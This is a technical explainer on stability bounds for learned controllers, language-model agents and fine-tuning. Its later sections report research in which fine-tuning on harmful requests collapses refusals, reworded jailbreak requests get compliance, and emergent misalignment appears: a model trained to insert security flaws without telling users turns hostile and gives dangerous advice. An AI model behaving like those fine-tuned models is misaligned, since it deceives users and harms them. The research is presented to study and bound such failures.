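Both environments settle at zero. In each, the expert's action sends x₁ to zero in one step and leaves x₂ multiplied by 0.2 at every step. The demonstrations start with x₁ = 0, so x₁ stays there, and the learner only sees the expert add −0.6·x₂ to the first coordinate. The network copies this, but the demonstrations don't show it how to respond to a non-zero x₁. If it adds a·x₁ to the first coordinate, each step multiplies x₁ by 1.4 + a in environment A and by −0.9 + a in environment B. These multipliers differ by 2.3, so at least one has an absolute value of 1.15 or more, whatever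 a is. At 1.15, an error grows about 1,080-fold in 50 steps. Environment A was stable only because x₂ fed back into x₁, and the copied action cancels that feedback.

The full construction adds a region where the expert follows a curve that the network can learn only approximately, and the resulting error moves x₁ away from zero. The argument depends on the learner having no information about which environment it is in. If the dynamics were known, the learner could be restricted to policies that keep the loop stable.

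The theorem covers every method that learns from the demonstrations alone, including offline reinforcement learning, as long as the resulting policy is smooth, depends only on the current state and has the same randomness at every state. For a wider class of random policies, Simchowitz and colleagues prove a weaker result, in which the exponential growth of errors stops earlier. Some policies outside these classes avoid this growth. For example, if the state x becomes ±1.2·x + u at each step, where u is the policy's action and the learner does not know the sign, a policy that subtracts 1.2·x at one step and adds it at the next reaches zero within two steps under either sign. No fixed smooth response can do this.

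When Simchowitz and colleagues ran behaviour cloning on the problem they constructed, the policy's error when acting in the environment rose during training, while its error on held-out expert data fell. Random actions did better than every learned policy they tried. A low prediction error on expert data is therefore no evidence that the loop between network and environment is stable.

If the environment may be unstable on its own, the factor becomes 2^H and applies to every learner, including those whose policies use randomness or memory. The proof needs a state with enough dimensions, about 37 for a 50-step task. Better data can prevent this exponential growth. If the expert's states are spread smoothly in all directions, and the learned policy is smooth and has a small enough training error, the error of plain behaviour cloning grows only in proportion to H. This holds even in an unstable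 environment, provided the expert stabilises it.

### Action chunking and noisy demonstrations

In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) analyse two remedies that roboticists already used. In action chunking, the network predicts the next ℓ actions and executes them without observing the state in between.

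Chunking helps only if the environment is stable on its own. The theorem also assumes that the learned policy is stable in the learner's own model of the environment, though this model may be wrong. Let both be stable with factor q and overshoot C, and let the policy have Lipschitz constant L. Two runs that start a chunk at distance d plan actions that differ by at most L·C·q^(k−1)·d at the k-th step. Adding up the effects of these differences shows that the distance at the end of the chunk is at most

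(C·q^ℓ + ℓ·L·C²·q^(ℓ−1))·d.

For C = L = 1 and q = 0.8, the factor in brackets is 1.8 for single actions, 1.45 for chunks of 10, 0.95 for chunks of 13 and 0.30 for chunks of 20. Long enough chunks therefore make the whole loop contract. The required chunk length grows only logarithmically with C and L. The final error is at most a constant times the training error, however long the task is.

Zhang and colleagues tested action chunking on a simulated robot arm that had to hang up a tool, using networks trained on 100 demonstrations. Executing slightly longer chunks of predicted actions raised the success rate sharply, while predicting longer sequences but executing only the first action helped much less. In this task, the network outputs target positions and a fast low-level controller tracks them, so the system the network controls is stable. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot without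 such a controller, chunking severely degraded performance.

For unstable environments, the recommended method is noise injection. The robot executes the expert's chosen action with random noise added, but the training data record the action without the noise. The data therefore include examples of the expert recovering from small disturbances. Equal noise in every direction is enough, because it pushes the state furthest in the directions where errors grow fastest. If the expert keeps the closed loop stable and the environment and policies are smooth, the error grows at most in proportion to the length of the task.

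On HalfCheetah, noise of about 0.4 per control signal, on a scale from −1 to 1, ruined performance when the training data recorded the noisy actions, but improved it when the data recorded the intended ones. The theorem assumes that the training data also includes demonstrations without noise, because noise shifts the expert's path in a nonlinear environment, and training only on shifted paths can leave an error that more data is unlikely to remove.

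On HalfCheetah, noise injection did about as well as DAgger and DART, two methods that repeatedly collect data from the expert during training. Zhang and colleagues note that the smoothness assumption fails for some controllers and that equal noise in all directions may not suit delicate manipulation.

### Rewards as tests of stability

In reinforcement learning, a policy's value function is the total reward it will collect from a given state, usually with later rewards discounted. If two runs approach each other, their totals will be similar as long as the reward varies smoothly with the state. For runs that start a distance d apart, with a reward of Lipschitz constant 1, a discount of λ per step and a contraction factor q, the totals differ by at most d·(1 + λq + λ²q² + …) = d/(1 − λq).

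Pfrommer and colleagues prove a converse. A system is incrementally stable if its value functions are Hölder continuous for every reward in a rich enough class and every suitable discount schedule. The class is rich enough if, for any two different states, at least one of its rewards differs clearly between them. One reward per state coordinate is enough. Hölder continuity is looser than Lipschitz continuity and means that |V(x) − V(y)| is at most a constant times ‖x − y‖^α, with α between 0 and 1. The theorem also requires a matching condition on how the total reward responds to a changed action, and it covers only deterministic systems and policies.

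A single fixed reward can miss instability. For example, if the map is x → −x and the reward is x, the total reward over any even number of steps is zero from every starting state, yet two runs that start 1 apart stay 1 apart at every step. An agent's final benchmark score has the same limitation, because two runs can earn the same score by quite different steps. A tester therefore also needs to compare intermediate states, such as which records the agent opened and which messages it sent.

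### Certifying a feedback loop that contains a network

An engineer who has a model of the environment can check the trained loop directly. The check compares two runs and, like LipSDP, relies on Δz_i·(Δv_i − Δz_i) never being negative for any neuron i. This condition is an incremental quadratic constraint, and other uncertain components can have one too. If a thruster's strength may be off by up to 5%, for example, the unplanned thrust can differ between the two runs by at most 5% of the difference in the command.

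Let Δx be the difference between the two states, Δr the difference between the external disturbances and Δy the difference between the outputs of interest. For a system whose only uncertain part is the network, the engineer looks for a positive definite matrix P, weights λ_i ≥ 0 and a number γ such that

Δx(k+1)ᵀPΔx(k+1) − Δx(k)ᵀPΔx(k) + ‖Δy‖² − γ²·‖Δr‖² + 2·Σ λ_i·Δz_i·(Δv_i − Δz_i) < 0

for all non-zero differences. The last sum is never negative, so the inequality still holds without it. Adding up the rest over all steps cancels every P term except the first and the last, which leaves

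Σ‖Δy‖² ≤ γ²·Σ‖Δr‖² + Δx(0)ᵀPΔx(0).

The incremental gain is therefore at most γ. With identical disturbances, the weighted distance between the runs shrinks at every step.

A simpler check, the small-gain test, replaces the network by its Lipschitz constant, but it can fail on a stable loop. In x(k+1) = 0.5·x(k) − 0.8·φ(x(k)) + r(k), where φ has a slope between 0 and 1, the test adds 0.5 and 0.8 to get 1.3, which is above the limit of 1. It adds them because the Lipschitz constant doesn't include the sign of the network's slope, and here the network's term is subtracted. The slope of the whole update with respect to x(k) lies between −0.3 and 0.5, so the loop contracts with factor 0.5 and its gain from r to x is at most 2.

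The full test keeps that information but involves every neuron at once. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* uses a fast Lipschitz method to summarise all but the last layer. The size of the remaining matrix inequality depends only on the last two layers and the environment. The method then adjusts the summary for up to ten rounds. The table gives the best bounds on the gain for networks with 50 neurons per layer that control a linear system with five state variables. They were computed on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory.

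| Layers | Full test | Small-gain test | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7.76 | 9.82 | 7.91 |
| 60 | 7.68 | 9.20 | 7.75 |
| 100 | Out of memory | 9.72 | 7.98 |
| 5,000 | Out of memory | 10.29 | 7.72 |

The full test ran out of memory at 80 layers and above. On networks of 20 to 120 layers, with 20 neurons per layer, the new method took about as long as small-gain tests. At 5,000 layers, the most precise Lipschitz method ran out of memory and ECLipsE took over an hour, so the bound in the table comes from a faster variant.

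In a more realistic example, one spacecraft docks with another. A network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons adds a correction to a standard controller, and the thrusters may be off by up to 5%. The bound on the gain from thrust disturbances to position and velocity was 1.15 with the full test, 1.23 with the new method and 1.79 with the small-gain test.

These certificates cover known linear dynamics with limited uncertainty. An engineer can also build a stable controller from recurrent equilibrium networks, but *React to Surprises* (Barbara, Wang et al., 2025) shows that a system can lose incremental stability when it combines nonlinear dynamics, partial observation and unknown disturbances. An agent that uses software tools typically faces all three.

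### Treating a language model as a disturbance

*Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) surveys work that puts language models into control systems and sorts it by how much of the classical guarantee remains.

- The model works at design time, for example by writing code for an industrial controller. Engineers verify the code before using it, so the guarantee is as strong as for any other code.
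- The model supervises. It sets targets or limits every few seconds or minutes, and a conventional controller does the rest and keeps its own stability.
- The model chooses the actions itself, as RT-2 does for a robot. Here the evidence is mostly empirical.

When the model supervises a controller, its output can be written as θ = θ* + δ, where θ* is the ideal setting and δ is the error. If the controller's action changes by at most L times the change in θ, the error changes the action by at most L·‖δ‖. A loop that is input-to-state stable then keeps the state within a range that depends on the size of the error. Other faults also have counterparts in control theory: a slow reply acts as a delay, and a failed call acts as a lost data packet.

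This kind of result bounds the model's effect on the system but gives almost no information about the model. Suppose a language model sets the target temperature for a room, software limits the target to between 18 and 22 degrees, and the room follows T(k+1) = 0.9·T(k) + 0.1·target. Two runs that start at the same temperature can never be more than 4 degrees apart. This holds however anyone words the model's instructions, and it would hold even if a random number generator chose the targets.

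Without such a hard limit, the bound on δ needs its own justification. Du and Chan assume that it holds with some probability. If each call has a 1% chance of exceeding the bound and calls are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 calls exceeds it is 63%. Their argument also uses ordinary rather than incremental input-to-state stability, so, like the bounded drift in the conversation experiments, it does not show that two runs approach each other. Du and Chan call the argument a design template rather than a theorem, and they found almost no proofs of closed-loop stability in the work they surveyed.

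The bank can still use this approach to protect customer records. If the account tool returns only the logged-in customer's records, no wording, long conversation or fine-tuning can make the assistant fetch another customer's details through it. That guarantee comes from the tool's access rules, so it would still hold if the bank replaced the model. It doesn't cover decisions the rules leave open, such as whether to approve a refund on the customer's own account.

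### When states and actions are text

Copying an expert is easier with text in one respect, because a language model can choose exactly the same token or tool call as the expert, while a network that outputs real numbers almost never matches the expert exactly. Suppose an agent makes 40 tool calls per task and, at each step along the expert's path, has a 0.5% chance of picking a different call from the expert. Its chance of ever leaving the path is at most 40 × 0.5% = 20%. This bound grows in proportion to the number of steps and doesn't require contraction.

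It also does not determine what happens after a departure. If one wrong call can spoil all the remaining steps, the expected number of spoiled steps can be as high as 0.2 × 40 = 8, but it is at most 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 if the agent always recovers within three steps. Zhang and colleagues describe incremental stability as the continuous counterpart of this ability to recover.

The theorems for continuous actions do not carry over to a language-model agent that uses tools, because several of their assumptions fail. They assume that small action errors have small effects, but one wrong digit in an account number opens a different customer's record. Action chunking requires an environment in which errors fade by themselves, but a ledger keeps every wrong payment until someone reverses it. The ledger's contraction factor is 1, so errors add up. A chunk for such an agent would be a script that runs without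 checking any results, which is risky when errors persist. The noise-injection theorem requires a smooth policy, but a language model's choice changes abruptly wherever tokens tie. The theorems also assume that the policy observes the whole state, whereas an agent observes only what its tools return.

There is no agreed measure of error either. Du and Chan ask what "the quantization error of a sentence" would be when agents coordinate by exchanging messages, and leave the question open.

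A tester could measure recovery by replaying recorded sessions, inserting one wrong tool call or one false tool result, and counting the steps until the agent's actions and the tool's records again match those of the undisturbed session. If the agent's actions are sampled randomly, the tester would have to compare many runs with the error and many without it. If the records never match again, the mistake was irreversible, and the system around the agent should require confirmation before that kind of call. Developers could also train the agent on sessions in which an expert recovers from inserted mistakes. This is analogous to noise injection, but no theorem here guarantees that it would work for text.

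## Bounding how far fine-tuning can change behaviour

When the vendor fine-tunes the bank's assistant, the bank has to compare two models rather than two runs of one model. A bound on the difference in their behaviour has two factors:

change in behaviour ≤ (sensitivity of behaviour to the weights) × (distance the weights move).

Each factor needs its own proof, and the product is useless if either is very large.

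### How far training moves the weights

Kozachkov, Wensing and Slotine (2022), in *Generalization in Supervised Learning Through Riemannian Contraction*, treat the optimiser as a dynamical system whose state is the weights. Suppose that the weights follow the average gradient of n training examples, and that no single gradient is longer than G. Replacing one example swaps one gradient for another, which changes the average by at most 2G/n. This acts as a lasting disturbance. If training contracts at rate r, the two runs end at most 2G/(rn) apart, once the effect of any difference in their starting weights has died out. (In a metric other than the Euclidean one, a conversion factor multiplies the bound.) Kozachkov and colleagues prove this for one example. The same argument for k replaced examples gives

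distance between the solutions ≤ 2Gk/(rn).

With G = 1, r = 0.1 and n = 1,000, replacing one example moves the solution by at most 0.02, and replacing all of them moves it by at most 20. The second bound is 2G/r, which doesn't depend on the size of the dataset. The theorem therefore guarantees little change from a few mislabelled or malicious examples, but not from a new training goal. Slowing training down doesn't tighten the bound, because halving the optimiser's speed halves both G and r.

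This property is a form of algorithmic stability, which means that replacing one training example barely changes the trained model's loss on any example. It implies that the expected loss on new data from the same source is close to the loss on the training data. This does not answer the bank's question, which concerns requests that may look nothing like the fine-tuning data.

### When training does not contract

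Gradient descent with very small steps contracts at rate r in the Euclidean norm only if the loss curves upwards by at least r in every direction, at every setting of the weights. Neural networks don't meet this condition. Swapping two hidden neurons, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, gives a different set of weights that computes the same function. A minimum of the loss therefore usually has an equivalent minimum elsewhere. Two runs that start at these minima stay where they are, so no choice of metric can make the system contract globally. The loss is also flat in some directions. In a ReLU network, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones leaves the output unchanged, so the loss stays constant as the weights are rescaled in this way.

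Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found in *The Butterfly Effect* that extremely small perturbations early in real training runs reliably make otherwise identical runs diverge. This sensitivity falls rapidly as training continues, so fine-tuning a trained model should be less sensitive than training from scratch. But they also found that perturbed fine-tuning runs can reach distinct minima. They measured the distance between weights both before and after matching equivalent neurons, because two networks can have very different weights and still compute the same function.

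One way to restore contraction is to add an anchor, a penalty of (λ/2)·‖θ − θ₀‖² that pulls the weights θ back towards their starting values θ₀. The anchor adds λ to the curvature in every direction. If the curvature of the loss is never below −2, an anchor with λ = 5 makes training contract at a rate of at least 3. An anchored run uses θ₀ at every step, so it retains the influence of the starting weights, which ordinary contraction would erase. Recall similarly keeps the question available to a looped transformer.

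Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, prove a bound on how far an anchored model moves when it trains on squared error. Let K be the Lipschitz constant of the model's outputs with respect to its weights near θ₀, and let E be the Euclidean length of the starting model's errors on all the new data. After training time t,

‖θ(t) − θ₀‖ ≤ 2·K·E·(1 − e^(−λt))/λ.

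Without an anchor, the bound is 2·K·E·t, which grows as long as training continues. For K = 1, E = 3 and t = 10, the bound is 60 without an anchor and 1.2 with an anchor of λ = 5. E is large when the new data require behaviour very different from the model's current behaviour, so a new goal weakens this bound too. A stronger anchor compensates, but Rahimi Afzal and colleagues note that it can make the model worse at the new task.

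### How far a weight change can move the output

To bound the second factor, send the same input through the old and the new network and follow the gap between their hidden states. Suppose that layer k multiplies its input by a matrix W(k) and applies an activation function with Lipschitz constant 1. Let ΔW(k) be the change in the matrix, h(k) the old network's hidden state, L(k) the Lipschitz constant of the new layer, and d(k) the gap after layer k. Inserting the output of the new layer applied to the old state gives

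d(k) ≤ L(k)·d(k−1) + ‖ΔW(k)‖·‖h(k−1)‖.

The gap starts at zero, so after N layers

d(N) ≤ Σ ‖ΔW(k)‖·‖h(k−1)‖·L(k+1)·…·L(N).

Each layer adds the change in its own output to the bound, multiplied by the Lipschitz constants of all later layers. Suppose a network has ten layers and the weight change shifts each layer's output by up to 0.01. The bound on the final gap is 0.065 if every L is 0.9, 0.1 if every L is 1, and 10.2 if every L is 2. In the last case, the first layer alone contributes 5.12 and the last layer 0.01. For a transformer with a Lipschitz bound like the 10^264 above, the bound on the gap is too large to be useful unless the weight change is confined to the last few layers.

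*Don't Forget the Nonlinearity* (Yin, Yang and Wang, 2025) states a similar bound for a method that fine-tunes activation functions instead of weights. The bound uses both the Lipschitz constants and the hidden states of the old network, so it leaves out the products of changes in different layers. If two layers each multiply by 1 and both change to 1.1, the output rises by 21%, but the bound gives 20%. The error is negligible for small updates, but a certificate has to include it.

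The bound depends on the norm of each matrix change, which the total distance between two sets of weights does not determine. In a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a random change whose entries have a combined Euclidean length of 1 multiplies the length of a hidden state by at most about 0.03. A change of the same size that acts in only one direction can multiply it by 1, which is 32 times as much. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular fine-tuning method, restricts each update to a few directions.

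### A guarantee from averaging over weight noise

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, avoid multiplying layer constants. They apply randomized smoothing, the noise method that certifies image classifiers, to the weights instead of the input. Take any score between 0 and 1, such as the share of forbidden requests that the assistant declines. Add Gaussian noise of standard deviation s to every weight and average the score over the noise. Fine-tuning then only shifts the centre of the noise distribution, and the average score cannot change by more than the total variation between the old and new distributions. Hence

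change in averaged score ≤ (weight distance) / (2.507·s),

where 2.507 is √(2π). This holds however sensitive the original network is.

With s = 0.01, the bound allows the score to change by up to 0.2 after a move of 0.005, and by any amount after a move of 0.05. The stability theorem permitted a move of 0.02 for one replaced example, which allows a change of up to 0.8. Chen and colleagues also use a tighter bound that depends on the starting score. If the averaged score starts at 0.9, it stays above 0.78 after a move of 0.005 but could fall to 0.24 after a move of 0.02.

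The guarantee covers models with noisy weights, so the vendor would have to deploy a noisy copy to benefit from it. Chen and colleagues found that one noisy copy usually scored about the same as the average over many.

They also measured how far real training moves the weights. Most distances in the table start from the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B. AdvBench is a set of harmful requests, and Alpaca is a set of general instructions.

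| Change | Distance |
|---|---|
| Ten training steps on AdvBench | 0.071 |
| Training on Alpaca, learning rate 0.000003 | 0.25 |
| Training on Alpaca, learning rate 0.00001 | 3.14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B to its base model | 25.98 |
| Qwen2.5-7B to its official successor, Qwen2.5-7B-1M | 152.06 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B to DeepSeek's distilled version | 358.99 |
| Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1,820.83 |

Every distance exceeds 0.01, which Chen and colleagues give as the limit of the guaranteed region. That limit may itself be too generous, because they set s to 0.003 in the main text but 0.03 in an appendix. If the averaged score starts at 0.9, the guaranteed score after a move of 0.01 is only 0.02 with the smaller s, but 0.83 with the larger. Even with the larger s, the guaranteed score after the shortest move in the table is only 0.14.

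### Random moves and trained moves

Random weight changes do surprisingly little harm until they reach a certain size. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 per weight lowered Qwen2.5-7B's coding score only from 0.88 to 0.80, even though its total length across seven billion weights was about 251. At 0.006, the score was zero. Chen and colleagues use the term "basin" for the region of weight space where performance holds up, and found that larger models have wider basins. In one test, they asked nine noisy copies of a model for a plan to hack a government database, using greedy decoding. The wording varied, but all nine refused.

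Noise of length 251 extends only about 0.003 along any one direction, so 251 is not a safe radius. When Chen and colleagues searched for the most damaging direction, the smallest step they tried destroyed every capability they tested.

Fine-tuning directions fall between these extremes. Moving from Qwen2.5-7B towards its official successor did about as little harm as moving in a random direction. Moving in the Alpaca direction did harm sooner. In the AdvBench direction, the model quickly learned to open its replies with "Sure, here is", and its safety score collapsed while its maths, coding and general scores held up. The AdvBench update damaged safety the most but was the shortest in the table. The move to the official successor was over 2,000 times as long.

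Chen and colleagues argue that random noise should do at least as much damage as well-intentioned fine-tuning, and that a model's resistance to noise therefore limits how much it can forget. Their results for a GPT-2 model with 127 million parameters do not support this for weight changes of equal length. Noise of length 390 raised the model's loss on its original training text from 3.05 to 7.41. Fine-tuning on C4, a collection of web pages, raised it to 8.53 with a weight change about a hundredth as long.

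Resistance to noise was still useful for comparing models. Chen and colleagues trained a second GPT-2 with noise added to its weights at every step. Fine-tuning on Alpaca then raised the loss on the original text from 2.97 to 3.37 for the noise-trained model and from 2.94 to 3.49 for the ordinary one. Training with noise appears to reduce forgetting, but it does not guarantee anything about a particular update.

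### An anchored update that improved safety

In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) used an anchor to repair the safety of VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model built from Qwen2.5-3B. Before the repair, VibeThinker-3B gave unsafe replies to 15.4% of harmful requests in their test, compared with 10.5% for Qwen2.5-3B.

At each step, they create 30 copies of the model with random changes to the weights, let a judge model score the copies' replies, and combine the changes into an update g(t) that favours the better copies. With learning rate α and anchor strength λ, the weights then follow

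θ(t+1) = θ(t) + α·g(t) − α·λ·(θ(t) − θ₀).

For α = 0.0005 and λ = 10, each step keeps 99.5% of the distance already travelled from θ₀ and adds the new update. If no update is longer than Γ before it is multiplied by α, the weights always stay within 0.1·Γ of θ₀. At step 150, where Latif and colleagues tested the model, the anchor lowers the limit modestly, from 0.075·Γ to 0.053·Γ.

As with Parcae's retention coefficients, a factor of 0.995 on the old state does not by itself make the whole update a contraction, because g(t) also depends on the weights. Latif and colleagues point out that contraction would require g to vary slowly enough with the weights. Here, its Lipschitz constant would have to be below 10.

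They tested each model on 200 harmful requests, with eight replies to each. GRPO is a common reinforcement learning method.

| Model | Unsafe replies | Accuracy on 200 maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B | 15.4% | 93.0% |
| Updated without an anchor | 13.8% | 91.5% |
| Updated with an anchor | 9.9% | 92.5% |
| Updated with GRPO | 15.2% | 88.0% |

The anchored model's rate of unsafe replies was 3.8 percentage points lower than that of the model without an anchor (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.1). Both runs used the same 30 training prompts and differed only in the anchor. GRPO trained on 1,000 prompts, so its result is not directly comparable. The size of the benefit is uncertain because each method had only one training run and the same judge model scored the replies in both training and testing.

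The anchored model also seemed more consistent when Latif and colleagues reworded requests in 20 styles. In the style that worked best against each model, VibeThinker-3B complied with 58.8% of harmful requests and the anchored model with 23.4%, though the measurement settings may have differed.

None of this is a guarantee. Latif and colleagues show that a bound on the weight distance would bound the change in the unsafe rate if that rate had a known Lipschitz constant near θ₀. They state that they did not estimate this constant or Γ, and they could not measure the weight distances because the released files did not include the trained weights. The bound also cannot explain the improvement, because an anchor to an unsafe model limits how much safer it can become as well as how much worse.

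### Measuring outputs instead of weights

The effect of a weight change depends so much on its direction that measuring how far the outputs move may be better. *RL's Razor* (2025) compares measures that might predict forgetting, the loss of performance on earlier tasks after training on a new one. The KL divergence from the original model to the fine-tuned one, measured on prompts from the new task, predicted forgetting best, with a score of 0.96. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) identifies this score as R², the share of the variation in forgetting that the measure accounts for. Measures of weight change scored between 0.34 and 0.58, and changes in activations scored 0.52 and 0.55. Some models forgot earlier tasks even though their weights had moved little.

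*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a much weaker relationship than *RL's Razor* did. Across its models, methods and datasets, the correlation between KL divergence and the drop in performance on other tasks was 0.52 (an R² of about 0.27). According to *Retaining by Doing*, the evidence in *RL's Razor* came mostly from synthetic tasks, which may explain part of the difference.

A KL divergence limits how much behaviour can change only on the kind of prompt for which it was measured. By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of 0.0002 between the old and new distributions of whole replies to forbidden requests limits the change in the disclosure rate to one percentage point. The same divergence measured on replies to ordinary customers would not limit the change on forbidden requests. Latif and colleagues note this problem in their own GRPO run. They applied the KL penalty while the model had a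 safety prompt but tested the model without one, so a small divergence during training did not limit the change in the test.

### Emergent misalignment

The hardest case for any argument from small changes is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task changes a model's behaviour broadly. Betley and colleagues described it in 2025. According to Chen and colleagues, Betley's team fine-tuned an aligned model on coding requests in which the assistant inserted security flaws without telling the user. The model then also gave dangerous advice and expressed hostility to humans when asked questions unrelated to code. A second model, trained on the same requests with secure code, remained aligned.

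The stability theorem can't rule this out. The two datasets have the same requests but different answers, so every example has changed and k = n. With G = 1 and r = 0.1, the two solutions could be 20 apart even if training contracted.

Chen and colleagues computed the direction in which each of two datasets first pushes the weights of Qwen2.5-7B, then moved the weights in each direction. General knowledge, measured by MMLU, held up equally well in both, but safety on AdvBench broke down at a much shorter distance in the insecure-code direction. Over a range of equal distances, then, one model is still safe and the other isn't, though their MMLU scores are similar. This is consistent with a model becoming misaligned while staying capable, but the evidence is indirect. They followed an initial gradient instead of measuring how far a misaligned model had moved, and AdvBench tests whether a model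 refuses harmful requests, not whether it produces hostile opinions unprompted.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) suggests why the change spreads. It compared a model's activations before and after narrow fine-tuning. The shifts on the training prompts had a moderate or high overlap with those on unrelated test prompts, so an update learned on the training prompts also affected the test prompts. Changing the learning schedule did not produce a strong run that learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned overall. The original model's activations on a test prompt also helped predict how aligned the fine-tuned model's answers would be.

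The distance between a prompt and the narrow training data, measured in the model's activations, does seem informative. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that it strongly predicts how misaligned the answer will be. This distance does not compare the old model with the new one. The result covers only supervised fine-tuning, and a strong prediction is not a bound on the worst case. But the vendor could use the distance to decide which of the bank's forbidden requests to test most heavily after an update, including requests that seem unrelated to the new training data.
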